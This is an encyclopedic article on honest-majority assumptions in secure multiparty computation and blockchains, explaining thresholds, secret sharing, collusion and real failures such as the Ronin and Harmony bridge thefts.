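# Honest-majority assumptions in secure computation and blockchains, and how they failed

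## What an honest-majority assumption claims

An honest-majority assumption is the condition that more than half of the participants in a jointly run system, or more than half of some resource they hold, follow the system's rules. Designers rely on it when several parties must run a system together and nobody is willing to trust any one of them alone. Secure multiparty computation (MPC) and blockchains both use it heavily. In MPC, several parties compute a function of their private inputs and learn only the output. For instance, a group of firms can work out its average wage without any firm showing its payroll to the others. In a blockchain, computers that belong to strangers keep a shared record of who has paid whom. The security proofs for many such systems show that certain guarantees hold if enough of the participants are honest.

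Computer scientists have worked with conditions of this kind since the early 1980s, at first for redundant hardware. Bitcoin, a currency launched in 2009, depends on one of them. Attackers have since gained majorities on smaller networks, including Ethereum Classic, and used them to reverse payments that the recipients had considered final.

### Honest, corrupt and Byzantine

Much of the vocabulary comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), which imagines generals around an enemy city. They can communicate only by messenger and must agree on one plan, although some of them may be traitors. The loyal generals follow the algorithm, and the traitors do whatever they like. A good algorithm brings all the loyal generals to the same plan and keeps a few traitors from making them adopt a bad one.

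Cryptographers divide the participants in a protocol into honest and corrupt parties. The protocol is the full set of rules for what each participant's software sends, computes and accepts. An *honest* party follows the protocol exactly, while a *corrupt* party is controlled by an adversary. A passive adversary only reads what the corrupt parties see, and an active one also makes them break the rules. Proofs usually assume that a single adversary controls all the corrupt parties, because accomplices who coordinate can do at least as much harm as those who do not.

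A *Byzantine fault* is any deviation from the protocol, whatever the cause. Lamport and his co-authors had in mind both a chip that malfunctions at random and a working processor controlled by a saboteur. Such faults are hard to handle because a faulty party can tell different parties different things. Suppose there are three generals, a commander and two lieutenants, and one of them is a traitor. A loyal lieutenant hears "attack" from the commander, but the other lieutenant reports that the commander said "retreat". The loyal lieutenant can't tell from the messages which of the two is lying.

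These words describe whether a party follows the protocol, not its character. A well-meaning operator with a misconfigured server commits Byzantine faults. Someone who enters an inflated salary into a joint wage computation, but carries out every step correctly, has followed the protocol. A party can also be honest and mistaken. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (He and Yu, 2026) explains this for panels of AI agents that vote on changes to computer systems. An agent that proves its identity, answers in time, signs one vote and approves a harmful change has broken no rule of the vote, so "honest" in that paper means compliant rather than correct.

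### Safety, liveness and the threshold

The guarantees are of two kinds, safety and liveness. *Recognizing Safety and Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1986) informally describes a safety property as stipulating that some "bad thing" does not happen, and a liveness property as stipulating that some "good thing" eventually does. Its formal definitions distinguish them by whether the damage can be repaired. A breach of safety happens at a definite moment and nothing the system does afterwards can undo it, whereas a liveness property never fails at a definite moment, because a system that has stalled for a year could still deliver tomorrow. In a payment network, safety means that participants never accept a wrong or contradictory result as settled, and liveness means that the network keeps settling new ones, so halting permanently violates liveness but not safety.

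Designers can trade safety against liveness by changing how many votes a decision needs. In *Real Life Is Uncertain. Consensus Should Be Too!*, Frank, Ponnapalli and colleagues (2025) calculated the odds for a classic voting protocol, Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance, on machines that each fail with probability 1%. With four machines and three votes needed, safety and liveness each have a 0.06% chance of failing. With five machines and four votes needed, the chance falls to 0.001% for safety but rises to 0.10% for liveness.

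A *threshold* is the largest share of corrupt parties, or of corrupt resources, under which the proof still holds. Depending on the protocol, it is often just under one half or just under one third. Frank and colleagues write that a system is usually guaranteed to be safe and live up to some number of faulty machines, and has no guarantees beyond that number. A system past its threshold may still run for years, but the proof is no longer a reason to expect it to.

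A cryptographer proves that a protocol is safe and live on the premise that fewer than half of the parties are corrupt. No theorem about the protocol can establish that premise, because it depends on who runs the machines, what they stand to gain and how well they guard their passwords. People who deploy the system need other reasons to believe it, and those reasons can be much weaker than the proof.

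### Blockchains and competing histories

A blockchain is a ledger that no single party keeps. Its entries are *transactions*, in which a payer states which coins go to whom and signs the statement digitally, with a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that anyone can check. The signature shows that the payer owned the coins, but it doesn't rule out that the payer had already signed them over to somebody else. A bank deals with this by keeping the only ledger and recording which payment came first. *Bitcoin*, the 2008 paper by the pseudonymous Nakamoto, proposed a currency that works without a bank, which required a way for strangers to agree on a single order of transactions.

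Participants therefore announce their transactions publicly, and some of them gather the announcements into batches called *blocks*. Each block contains a hash of the block before it. A hash is a short fingerprint of a piece of data that changes if anyone alters a single character. The blocks thus form a chain, and nobody can change an old entry without replacing every block after it.

So far nothing makes the chain unique. Two participants may publish different valid next blocks at almost the same moment, and because messages take time to travel, part of the network hears of one first and part hears of the other. An attacker can also deliberately build a rival branch that starts just before a payment and leaves it out. Participants need a rule for choosing between branches that each can apply alone and that leads them all to the same choice. Bitcoin's rule is, roughly, to follow the branch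 with the most computing work behind it. When participants switch branches, the recently accepted blocks of the old branch drop out of the record, which is called a *reorganization*. If one of those blocks held the payment for goods that a seller has already shipped, the buyer can spend the same coins again, which is called a *double spend*.

### Why an open network does not count heads

A vote among participants would work in a consortium of nine banks, since everyone knows who the nine are. Bitcoin and its successors, however, let anyone join without permission. *Permissionless Consensus* (Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden, 2023), a mathematical treatment of such open networks, identifies three difficulties that a closed group does not have: the protocol has no information about who will run it, participants come and go at any time, and each participant can appear under any number of names. A rule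 such as "more than two-thirds of the participants must agree" is not well defined if nobody knows how many participants there are.

The *Sybil problem* is that one participant can pose as many. In *The Sybil Attack*, a 2002 paper from Microsoft Research, Douceur distinguished entities, the actual participants, from the identities they present to others. Two strangers can show over a network that they are separate entities only by doing something at the same time that one of them could not do alone, such as solving two computational puzzles within a time limit. Douceur proved that a participant with a hundred times the resources of the weakest admissible member can still pass for a hundred members. If the puzzles do not all come at the same time, a single machine can solve them one after another and acquire as many identities as it likes. Letting accepted members vouch for newcomers does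 not prevent this, because a group of attackers large enough to supply the required vouchers can admit any number of invented members. Douceur concluded that without a central authority to certify identities, a large system cannot in practice rule out the attack.

Bitcoin keeps the puzzles but does not count participants. Nakamoto observes that anyone able to obtain many internet addresses could subvert a system of one vote per address, and proposes "one-CPU-one-vote" instead. In this system, called proof of work, the participants who solve the puzzles are *miners*, and their weight is their *hashrate*, the number of attempts they make per second. Splitting the same machines among a thousand names produces no more solutions. The main alternative, proof of stake, gives voting weight to coins that participants, called *validators*, have locked up as a deposit. A thousand accounts with one coin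 each have the same weight as one account with a thousand coins. In the terminology of *Byzantine Generals in the Permissionless Setting* (2021), every participant has a resource balance, which helps determine who may update the shared record.

Weighting participants by hashrate or coins prevents an attacker from gaining a majority by creating many identities, but it also changes what a majority is. An attacker can buy a majority of hashrate or coins more directly than a majority of known banks.

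Agreement can be impossible even when every participant is honest. Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden show that no protocol reaches agreement reliably if participants cannot tell which of the others registered are currently active and messages can be delayed for an unknown length of time. If half of the network is silent, those participants may be offline or their messages may be late, and the rest cannot distinguish the two cases. Thresholds such as "less than half" therefore depend on assumptions about timing and participation, which popular accounts usually leave out.

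### Four claims in one phrase

Someone who calls a network secure because most of it is honest makes at least four claims, and each can be false while the others are true.

An "honest majority" can mean different thresholds, even within one paper. The introduction of Nakamoto's paper requires honest nodes to have more computing power than any cooperating group of attackers, whereas the abstract requires a majority of all the computing power. If honest miners hold 40% and two hostile groups that will not work together hold 30% each, the network meets the introduction's condition but not the abstract's. Nakamoto argues that self-interest makes either condition likely to hold, because a greedy attacker who had more computing power than everyone else "ought to find it more profitable to play by the rules" and collect the new coins that miners earn. That is plausible for an attacker whose wealth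 is in the currency, but self-interest gives no protection against one who gains from damaging it.

An honest-majority assumption must also specify what is being counted. Suppose ten people mine and one of them controls 60% of the hashrate. If only that miner is corrupt, nine of the ten participants are honest, but there is no honest majority because the protocol counts hashrate.

Someone other than the owner may also control hashrate or deposits. A miner may let the operator of a mining pool, which combines the hashrate of many miners, decide what goes into a block. A holder of coins may lend them out. The outcome depends on who directs the hashrate or the deposits when the vote takes place, and a register of owners may not show that.

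The remaining claim is that faults occur independently across the parties, which affects how likely they are to lose their honest majority. Suppose an adversary corrupts each of nine parties within a year with probability 0.2, independently of the rest. The honest majority is lost if five or more are corrupt. The probability that exactly k are corrupt is C(9,k) × 0.2^k × 0.8^(9−k), where C(9,k) is the number of ways to pick k parties out of nine. This gives 1.65% for five, 0.28% for six and 0.03% for seven or more, or about 2% in total.

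If the same nine parties all run from one cloud account, which the adversary takes over with probability 0.2, each party still has a 20% risk of corruption, and the average number of corrupt parties is still 1.8. But the adversary now corrupts either all nine parties or none, so the honest majority fails 20% of the time.

Most real arrangements fall between these two cases. The middle row of the table assumes a 5% chance that one shared cause, such as a flaw in software that everyone uses, compromises all the parties at once. The remaining risk is independent for each party and set so that each party's total risk stays at 20%.

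| Source of each party's 20% risk | Chance of a corrupt majority, 9 parties | Chance of a corrupt majority, 21 parties |
|---|---|---|
| Separate, independent attacks | 2.0% | 0.1% |
| 5% chance of a shared cause, the rest independent | 5.7% | 5.0% |
| One account behind all parties | 20% | 20% |

Going from nine parties to twenty-one makes failure about twenty times rarer if the attacks are independent, but if they have even a modest shared cause, the twelve extra parties barely reduce the risk.

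Frank and colleagues make the same kind of calculation for Raft, a widely used protocol that guards only against crashes. Nine machines that each fail with probability 8% are safe and live 99.97% of the time, the same as three machines that each fail with probability 1%. These figures assume independent faults for simplicity, but the paper gives good reasons to doubt that assumption in practice. Faults cluster around software updates, disks that share the same vibration or temperature fail in similar patterns, and a newly discovered flaw in a security chip puts every machine that relies on it at risk. The 99.97% is therefore better read as what a group of machines could achieve if they failed independently.

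The proofs are still correct, because they don't require the corrupt parties to be independent. A Byzantine threshold limits how many parties are corrupt but lets them collude as closely as they like, as both He and Yu and *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) point out. People rely on independence earlier, when they argue that the number of corrupt parties will stay below the threshold because the parties have different names, owners or addresses. If all nine run from one account, the chance that the proofs' premise is false rises from 2% to 20%.

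## Thresholds in secure multiparty computation

The ideal way to compute on private data would be to use a computer that everyone trusts to take the inputs, return the results and reveal nothing else. Multiparty computation replaces that computer with messages among the parties. *Multiparty Computation, an Introduction* (Cramer, Damgård and Nielsen, 2009) defines security by comparison with the trusted computer. A protocol is private against a group of parties who pool what they see if everything they learn could be worked out from their own inputs and outputs. Those outputs can still reveal other people's inputs. If two people compute the sum of their salaries, each can subtract their own to find the other's.

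The number of corrupt parties a protocol can tolerate depends on whether they only spy or also cheat, how the parties can communicate, and whether the honest parties must be guaranteed a result. Several of the thresholds follow from the number of points needed to determine a curve.

### Splitting a secret into shares

Many of these protocols build on a scheme that Shamir (1979) proposed in *How to Share a Secret* for guarding cryptographic keys. The owner of a secret splits it into n pieces, called *shares*, so that any t+1 of them determine the secret and any t reveal nothing about it. Two points determine a straight line, three determine a parabola, and t+1 determine a polynomial of degree t, meaning one whose highest power of x is t. The owner picks a random polynomial of this degree whose value at x = 0 is the secret. Party 1 receives the value at x = 1 as its share, party 2 receives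 the value at x = 2, and so on.

The arithmetic is modulo a prime number larger than both n and the secret. Modulo 11, for example, every whole number counts as its remainder after division by 11, which is always between 0 and 10, so 12 counts as 1 and −3 counts as 8. Division also works. Dividing by 2 is the same as multiplying by 6, because 2 × 6 = 12, which counts as 1.

Suppose there are three parties, one of whom may be a spy, so n = 3 and t = 1. Party 1's secret is 3. It draws the slope 2 at random, so the line is 3 + 2x and the shares are 5, 7 and 9. Party 3 sees only the 9. For each possible secret from 0 to 10, exactly one line starts at that secret and passes through 9 at x = 3, and party 1 was equally likely to draw any of these lines. Party 3 therefore learns nothing about the secret, however powerful its computers are. But if parties 2 and 3 pool their shares, they can see that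 the line rises by 2 from x = 2 to x = 3, and following it back two steps from 7 gives them the secret, 3.

A higher t protects the secret against the theft of more shares but makes the secret easier to lose. If the owner also wants to recover the secret when t shares are missing, the remaining n − t shares must number at least t+1, so n must be at least 2t+1. Shamir recommended n = 2t+1 for keys. If any five of nine shares suffice, the owner can lose four, and a thief who copies four of the remaining five still learns nothing. Even storing a secret therefore requires an honest majority if t dishonest parties must be unable to read it or to prevent its recovery by withholding their shares.

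### Computing on the shares

Suppose party 2 has the private number 4 and shares it along the line 4 + x. To add the two secrets, each party adds the two shares it holds, without sending any message. To multiply them, each party can start by multiplying its two shares.

| | Secret | Party 1 | Party 2 | Party 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares on 3 + 2x | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| Shares on 4 + x | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
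| Sums, modulo 11 | 7 | 10 | 2 | 5 |
| Products, modulo 11 | 12 = 1 | 3 | 9 | 8 |

The sums lie on the line 7 + 3x, so any two parties can recover the 7 from their sums. The products lie on (3 + 2x)(4 + x) = 12 + 11x + 2x², which is 1 + 2x² modulo 11. This is a parabola, so it takes all three parties to find its value at x = 0. The formula is three times the first value minus three times the second plus the third, which gives 9 − 27 + 8 = −10. This is 1 modulo 11, the correct product. Two parties who treated their products as points on a line would get 8, 6 or 0, depending on the pair.

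Multiplying two curves of degree t generally produces a curve of degree 2t, which takes 2t+1 points to determine. The method therefore needs an honest majority even if nobody cheats, because n = 2t parties would provide one point too few.

Each multiplication raises the degree, so the parties have to bring it back down every time. In the version that Cramer and his co-authors describe, each party treats its product as a new secret and shares it along a fresh random line. Suppose the three parties share their products 3, 9 and 8 along 3 + x, 9 + 4x and 8 + 5x. Party 1 then receives 4, 2 and 2, applies the formula for three points and gets 12 − 6 + 2 = 8. In the same way, party 2 gets 4 and party 3 gets 0. The numbers 8, 4 and 0 lie on the line 1 + 7x, so the parties again hold shares of the product on a line, and nobody has seen the product itself. Any feasible computation can be broken down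 into additions and multiplications, so the parties can carry it out this way.

No method can tolerate spies among half of the participants if the spies have unlimited computing power. *Completeness Theorems for Non-Cryptographic Fault-Tolerant Distributed Computation* (Ben-Or, Goldwasser and Wigderson, 1988) states this limit. Cramer and colleagues prove it with two people, Alice and Bob, who each hold one bit and want to know only whether both bits are 1. If Alice holds a 0, she already knows that the answer is no, so she should learn nothing about Bob's bit.

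Suppose Alice holds a 0. If Bob also holds a 0, he must not be able to tell what Alice holds, so their conversation must also have been possible if she held a 1. If Bob holds a 1, the same conversation must be impossible with Alice holding a 1, because otherwise two people who both hold a 1 would sometimes get the wrong answer. Alice can therefore learn Bob's bit by checking afterward whether the conversation would have been possible had she held a 1. The same argument applies to larger groups if Alice plays one half of the parties and Bob the other half. Alice's check may take longer than any computer can manage, and protocols based on hard mathematical problems rely on this.

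### Liars and the one-third bound

An active adversary can also make its parties report false shares. Suppose the three parties want to reveal the secret 3 from the shares 5, 7 and 9, but party 3 announces 10. The three pairs of announced shares give the secrets 3, 8 and 1. Each answer is consistent with exactly one party lying, so the honest parties cannot tell who lied. A fourth party would hold the share 3 + 2 × 4 = 11, which is 0 modulo 11. The announced shares would then be 5, 7, 10 and 0, and only the line 3 + 2x passes through three of these points, so the honest parties could recover the secret and identify the liar.

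Engineers use the same principle in error-correcting codes, which repair messages damaged in transmission. Suppose n parties announce shares of a secret, the true shares lie on a curve of degree t, and up to t of the announcements are false. The true curve then fits all but at most t of the announcements. If a second curve of degree t did too, the two curves would share at least n − 2t points. But two different curves of degree t cross at no more than t points, so if n − 2t is greater than t, meaning n is at least 3t+1, only the true curve can fit that many announcements.

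With n = 3t parties this can fail. Two curves can cross at t of the parties' points. If t of the other 2t parties announce values from one curve and the remaining t from the other, either group may be lying.

Besides lying when a value is revealed, a cheater can hand out inconsistent shares of its own input or lie during a multiplication. Multiplying shares gives points on a curve of degree 2t, so by the same counting, correcting t errors would take 4t+1 parties. Ben-Or and colleagues solved both problems with only 3t+1.

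To share a secret input, a party called the dealer draws a random surface instead of a curve and gives each party one row and one column of it. Each pair of parties compares the values where their rows and columns cross. If the values differ, the dealer must publish them, and if there are too many complaints against the dealer, the parties replace its input with zero. For multiplication, each party shares its own shares again. From these, the parties compute check values that depend only on the errors cheaters introduced. The parties can use them to identify the wrong entries without learning anything that honest parties hold.

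The 1988 paper was an extended abstract that left out many details. No full proof appeared until 2011, when Asharov and Lindell published *A Full Proof of the BGW Protocol for Perfectly-Secure Multiparty Computation*. They also added a new multiplication step, which seemed necessary when between a quarter and a third of the parties are corrupt.

Chaum, Crépeau and Damgård (1988), in *Multiparty Unconditionally Secure Protocols*, reached the one-third threshold independently and presented it at the same conference. Their protocol can catch a dealer who hands out inconsistent shares. The dealer produces a second, random set of shares, and another party tosses a coin to decide whether the dealer must open the second set or the sum of the two sets. If the original shares were inconsistent, at least one of these is inconsistent too, so the dealer has at least an even chance of being exposed if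 the party tossing the coin is honest. Many rounds of this check leave a small probability that a cheater escapes, an error that the protocol of Ben-Or et al. does not have.

Both groups showed that the one-third threshold cannot be improved in this setting. Chaum and colleagues refer to the Byzantine generals problem, in which one traitor among three can prevent the loyal generals from agreeing. If parties cannot agree on a single message, they may also fail to agree on the result of a computation.

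### One half with a broadcast channel

Much of a dishonest party's power comes from telling different parties different things. Rabin and Ben-Or (1989), in *Verifiable Secret Sharing and Multiparty Protocols with Honest Majority*, therefore assumed a broadcast channel, on which everyone receives the same message and knows who sent it. They also accepted an exponentially small probability of error. The parties can then compute any function as long as a majority of them is honest. Beaver, in *Multiparty Protocols Tolerating Half Faulty Processors*, reached the same threshold by a different technique. Both the broadcast channel and the chance of error are necessary. Ben-Or, Goldwasser and Wigderson had shown that, even with a broadcast channel, error-free protocols work only if fewer than one third of the parties are dishonest.

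The main tool of Rabin and Ben-Or lets a party recognize a false share without relying on true shares to outvote it. Suppose an honest dealer, working modulo 11, gives party 3 the share 9 and a random tag, say 4. The dealer gives party 1 a random multiplier, say 2, and the total 9 + 2 × 4 = 17, which is 6 modulo 11. Party 1 learns nothing about the share from these two numbers, because for every possible share some tag produces the same total. When party 3 later hands over its share and tag, party 1 checks that they produce the total 6. To pass off 10 as its share, party 3 would need the tag 9, which it can't work out without knowing the multiplier. Its chance of guessing the tag is one in ten modulo 11, and roughly one in 10¹⁹ modulo a 64-bit prime.

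The parties can now discard false shares. With 2t+1 parties and t liars, t+1 genuine shares remain, which is just enough to determine a curve of degree t. If the dealer may be corrupt too, the parties need further checks, and they use the broadcast channel to settle disputes.

According to *Efficient Multiparty Computations with Dishonest Minority*, one of these further checks is weaker than its designers thought, because it is not secure against an adaptive adversary, who watches the protocol run and then chooses whom to corrupt next. The paper replaced the faulty part and made the protocol faster. The one-half threshold still held, but anyone who had deployed the original protocol would have had less protection than the published theorem stated.

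### Without an honest majority

The thresholds above hold against adversaries with unlimited computing power, except for the small probability of error. Cryptographic protocols instead assume that certain mathematical problems are too hard for the adversary to solve. Under this assumption, Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson showed in 1987 that parties can compute any function privately, no matter how many of them are spies. Against active cheaters, their protocol guarantees a correct result if fewer than half of the parties cheat.

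Later protocols also protect against an actively corrupt majority, up to n − 1 of the n parties, but give a weaker guarantee. Cramer and his co-authors call these protocols *unfair* because a single corrupt party can learn the result and then make the protocol fail, so that the honest parties learn nothing. In a sealed-bid auction, a bidder could find out that it had lost, break off the computation and demand a new round.

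The best-known protocols of this type are the SPDZ family, which dates from 2012. They split each number into n random summands. Modulo 11, the number 3 might become 5 + 10 + 10, and any two of these summands reveal nothing about the original number. They also split a checksum, the number multiplied by a secret key that no single party knows, in the same way. A cheater who changes its summand must change the checksum to match, which requires guessing the key. If the guess is wrong, the honest parties notice the mismatch and stop. One honest party is enough to keep the inputs private and to reject a false result. But recovering a number takes all n summands, so any party can block the result by staying silent. In the terms introduced earlier, such a protocol remains safe under a corrupt majority but does not guarantee liveness.

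Designers have tried to make it harder for a party to learn the result and quit before the others learn it, for instance by releasing the result gradually. Cleve (1986), in *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips*, proved that no such technique can work for every function if half of the parties may be corrupt. The proof concerns two parties who want to toss a fair coin by exchanging messages over r rounds. An honest party has to output a bit even if the other stops sending messages, so at each point it has a fallback bit ready. Before the first message, the two parties' fallback bits are independent and, if each is fair, agree half the time. At the end they should always agree, so at least one message must make them more likely to agree.

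A cheater that wants the outcome 0 can exploit that message. It runs the protocol correctly up to the critical round and looks at its own current bit. If the bit is 0, it sends the message, which makes the other party's fallback more likely to be 0 too, and then quits. If the bit is 1, it quits without sending the message, which leaves the other party with an older fallback that is less correlated with the 1.

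Cleve averaged the effect over 4r+1 strategies of this kind. If honest parties always agree, at least one of the strategies shifts the probability of some outcome away from one half by at least 1/(8r+2). With 10 rounds, the favoured side comes up at least 51.2% of the time, and with 100 rounds at least 50.1%. This minimum advantage shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of rounds, but cryptographers want it to shrink much faster. Relying on hard mathematical problems doesn't prevent the attack, because the cheater only has to follow the protocol and then stop.

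Cleve extended the result to n parties by having each of the two players simulate half of them. If the parties had a method for computing every function fairly, they could toss a fair coin by adding one random bit from each party and taking the last binary digit of the sum. Fair coin tossing is impossible, so no such method exists, though it may still be possible to compute particular functions fairly.

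For a long time, it was unclear how close practical protocols could come to Cleve's limit. Cleve described a protocol in which the parties toss many coins in turn and take the majority, so that quitting spoils only one toss. Its bias is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of rounds. Beimel, Omri and Orlov note in *Protocols for Multiparty Coin Toss With Dishonest Majority* that the best known protocols did no better than this for more than two decades.

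The next table collects the thresholds for n parties.

| Adversary | Conditions | Corrupt parties tolerated | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive, unlimited computing power | Private channels | Fewer than n/2 | Privacy and a correct result |
| Passive, limited computing power | A hard mathematical problem | Up to n − 1 | Privacy and a correct result |
| Active, unlimited computing power | Private channels, no error | Fewer than n/3 | Privacy and a correct result for all honest parties |
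| Active, unlimited computing power | Private channels, broadcast, tiny error | Fewer than n/2 | Privacy and a correct result for all honest parties |
| Active, limited computing power | A hard mathematical problem | Fewer than n/2 | Privacy and a correct result for all honest parties |
| Active, limited computing power | A hard mathematical problem | Up to n − 1 | Privacy and no false result, but a cheater may learn the result and stop the protocol |

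"Honest majority" is thus too coarse a description of what MPC needs. Three servers can tolerate one that only spies by using the simplest protocol in the table, but they need a broadcast channel or a cryptographic assumption to guarantee a result when one actively cheats.

### Collusion leaves no trace

The other servers can often notice if one stops or sends inconsistent shares, but not if it only spies. Ben-Or and colleagues use the word "gossip" for corrupt parties that send exactly the messages the protocol prescribes but share what they learn with each other. Their messages therefore look the same as those of honest parties. If parties 2 and 3 in the example combine their 7 and 9, neither party 1 nor an auditor who inspects every protocol message can detect it. Years of operation without a known leak are thus weak evidence that the parties did not collude.

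Parties who keep their shares can still collude years after the computation ends. Cramer and his co-authors assume that whoever corrupts a party obtains everything it has ever received, because other parties can't check that it deleted anything and even a well-meaning party may find deletion difficult. For long-lived secrets such as keys, Shamir suggested regularly replacing the curve while keeping the secret. A thief who steals one share this year and another next year then holds points on two different curves, which can't be combined to recover the secret. This helps against thieves who break into one server at a time, but not against parties who collude using shares from the same period.

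Rabin and Ben-Or point out that their theorem does not prevent a corrupt party from sending everything it holds to an honest one. The honest party could then know as much as a group of t+1 parties. Their remedy is to protect the computation against t+1 colluders instead of t, which requires at least 2t+3 parties.

A threshold also treats all groups of the same size alike, although some parties are much more likely to collude than others. Hirt and Maurer, whose work Cramer et al. summarize, replaced the threshold with a list of the groups that might be corrupt. Perfect security against parties that only spy is possible exactly when no two groups on the list together include everyone, and against parties that actively cheat, exactly when no three groups do.

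Suppose 40 parties are split into two rival camps of 20. Up to 18 members of one camp might cheat together, but a group drawn from both camps would have at most three members. A protocol that limits only the number of cheaters would have to withstand any 18 of the 40, which is impossible without error because 18 is more than a third. But any three of the possible cheating groups include at most 39 parties between them, so a protocol designed around a list of those groups can be secure, as long as the list includes every group that might cheat.

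### The Danish sugar-beet auction

The first large-scale use of MPC took place in Denmark in January 2008, and it relied on three parties not colluding. *Secure Multiparty Computation Goes Live* (Bogetoft, Christensen and colleagues, 2009) describes its origins. Several thousand Danish farmers grew sugar beets under contracts with Danisco, the only company that processed them. When the European Union cut its support for beet production, the contracts had to move to the farms where growing beets was still profitable. The organizers chose a nationwide auction in which each farmer would state how much they would buy or sell at every possible price, and the auctioneer would find the price at which supply matched demand.

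Nobody was an obvious choice for auctioneer. Danisco could have learned from the bids how productive a farm was and used that in later price negotiations. Danisco did not want the growers' association to run the auction alone, since some contracts served as security for farmers' debts to the company. An outside consultancy would have been expensive, and the two sides would still have had to agree on how it should handle the data.

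They instead split the job among three servers, run by Danisco, the growers' association and the research project that had developed the system. A program on each farmer's computer divided the bid into Shamir shares and encrypted one for each server. A single server saw only random-looking numbers, but any two together could have reconstructed every bid.

About 1,200 farmers took part. Each bid covered 4,000 possible prices, and the servers processed some 9 million numbers. They added up supply and demand on the shares, as in the example above, and searched for the right price by repeatedly halving the range, which took about 12 comparisons. The computation lasted about 30 minutes, and production rights for some 25,000 tons of beets changed hands. In a survey of the bidders, 78% agreed that it was important to keep their bids confidential.

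The designers guarded only against spying. According to Bogetoft and colleagues, none of the three parties seriously suspected the others of active cheating. They mainly wanted to avoid holding the bids and being responsible for a leak. A server that deviated from the protocol might have falsified the price, and the security proof did not cover that case.

The farmers had fairly good reasons to trust the arrangement. Danisco and the growers' association had opposing interests, so they were unlikely to collude. The researchers were the weaker point, because either side could have read all the bids with only their help. The research project had also built the software for all three servers, so a flaw in it could have exposed several shares at once. The arrangement was still better than a single auctioneer, who could have read the bids alone. But the auction would have run just as smoothly if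 two of the server operators had pooled their shares, so its success shows only that the computation worked.

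## How committees holding shared keys were broken

If the operators of an MPC system secretly pool their shares, the people whose data they read may never find out. Theft of cryptocurrency is easier to observe because the transfers appear on a public ledger, so thefts from the committees that guard it are a good record of how thresholds fail in practice. Anyone who has the secret key to an address can spend the coins there, so a service with hundreds of millions of dollars at one address doesn't want a single employee or server to have that key. In *threshold custody*, n signers share control of the coins, and any m of them can approve a transfer.

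Choosing m in an m-of-n committee means trading safety against liveness. A thief needs m signers, while the loss of n − m + 1 keys freezes the coins permanently. In a 2-of-5 committee, three signers can lose their keys without freezing the coins, but a thief needs only two signers.

### Multi-signature wallets and threshold signatures

One of two common ways to build such a committee is a *multi-signature wallet*, in which each signer has a complete key. A program on the blockchain controls the coins and pays out when it receives valid signatures on the same transaction from m of the listed keys. Anyone can check afterwards which keys signed.

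A *threshold signature* is made with a key that the signers hold only as shares. They use MPC to produce the signature without ever putting the key together. Suppose the secret 3 from the earlier example, with shares 5, 7 and 9 modulo 11, is now a signing key. In the Schnorr scheme, a common type of digital signature, the signer multiplies the key by a number that depends on the transaction and adds a one-time random number. If these numbers are 2 and 4, the result is 2 × 3 + 4 = 10.

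The committee also shares the random number, 4, along the line 4 + x, so the parties hold 5, 6 and 7. Each party doubles its share of the key and adds its share of the random number, which gives 4, 9 and 3. These values lie on the line 10 + 5x, so any two parties can work out the 10 from their results without seeing the key. The blockchain receives one ordinary signature, which doesn't show who took part.

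Both designs assume that fewer than m signers are compromised. A signer is compromised if the adversary can get its signature on a transaction of the adversary's choosing, whether by stealing the key, taking over the signer's computer, or deceiving the signer. In practice, security depends on how many separate break-ins or deceptions it takes to collect m signatures, which can be far fewer than m.

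Several of the largest thefts were from *bridges* between blockchains. A bridge locks up coins on one blockchain and issues tokens of equal value on another. The Singapore High Court's *Fantom Foundation Ltd v Multichain Foundation Ltd and another* (2024) compares these tokens to IOUs. The bridge releases the coins to anyone who returns the tokens, so the signers who approve releases control all the locked coins.

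### Keys in one company's hands

Ronin is a blockchain that the company Sky Mavis built for its online game, Axie Infinity. Withdrawals from its bridge needed signatures from five of nine validators. Sky Mavis ran four of them, so it seemed that a thief would have to compromise at least one other operator.

Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022) explains how attackers obtained signatures from five of the bridge's validators. Sky Mavis ran four of them, and the Axie DAO, a separate organization, ran the fifth. In November 2021, Sky Mavis was struggling with a surge of users and asked the Axie DAO for help. The Axie DAO allowed Sky Mavis to sign transactions on its behalf. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody revoked the permission. Attackers later tricked a Sky Mavis employee with a targeted phishing message, gained control of the company's four validators, and used the old permission to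 get the fifth signature. On March 23, 2022, they took 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC, a token pegged to the dollar. The stolen funds were worth roughly $625 million, according to Blockworks' *Sky Mavis’ Ronin Network Bridge Exploited for Over $625M*.

Nobody at Sky Mavis noticed the theft for six days, until a user reported that they couldn't withdraw 5,000 ether. The company admitted in its post-mortem, *Back to Building*, that it had no proper system for tracking large outflows.

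Suppose the other five validators were independent of Sky Mavis and of one another, except for the forgotten permission. That permission let a thief succeed by breaking into Sky Mavis alone. Without it, the thief would have needed only one more break-in, at any other operator. The committee of nine therefore never offered the protection of five independent signers, even when its permissions were in order.

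Two days after disclosing the theft, Sky Mavis blamed the small number of validators, which was only partly right because additional validators on its own network would have been compromised along with the first four. The company had originally required only five signatures because some validators kept lagging behind the chain. It now raised the requirement to eight of nine. Under that rule, the thieves would have needed to compromise three more operators, but two stalled validators could block every withdrawal.

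Horizon, a bridge run by the blockchain project Harmony, had an even lower threshold. Any two of its five validators could approve a transfer, according to the security firm Halborn. If each validator independently has a 10% risk of compromise in a given year, the chance that at least two of the five are compromised is 1 − 0.9⁵ − 5 × 0.1 × 0.9⁴, or 8.1%. A single key with the same 10% risk would be almost as safe, and if the risk per validator exceeds about 13%, the single key is safer. Requiring three signatures would cut the committee's risk to 0.9%, and requiring four would cut it to 0.05%.

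These figures assume independent signers, which Harmony did not have. In a statement quoted by Coincover, Harmony said that it stored the keys itself, encrypted them twice, and gave no machine access to more than one key in readable form. The attackers still decrypted several. According to *Kill Chain*, by the pseudonymous writer diffuser, Harmony said the attackers had phished a developer, entered its internal systems and obtained at least two validator keys there. Keeping the keys on separate machines did not help enough when one intruder could reach those machines from inside the same organization.

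CertiK's *Harmony Incident Analysis* found that the thieves took about $97 million in twelve transactions on June 23, 2022. Harmony noticed much faster than Sky Mavis had. In Blockworks' *Harmony’s Cross-Chain Horizon Bridge Hacked for $100M*, Harmony said that same day that it had discovered the theft that morning. Merkle Science's *Hack Track* reports that Harmony then raised the threshold on the Ethereum side of the bridge to four of five keys. The higher threshold protects better against the theft of individual keys, but not against an intruder who can reach all five at one company.

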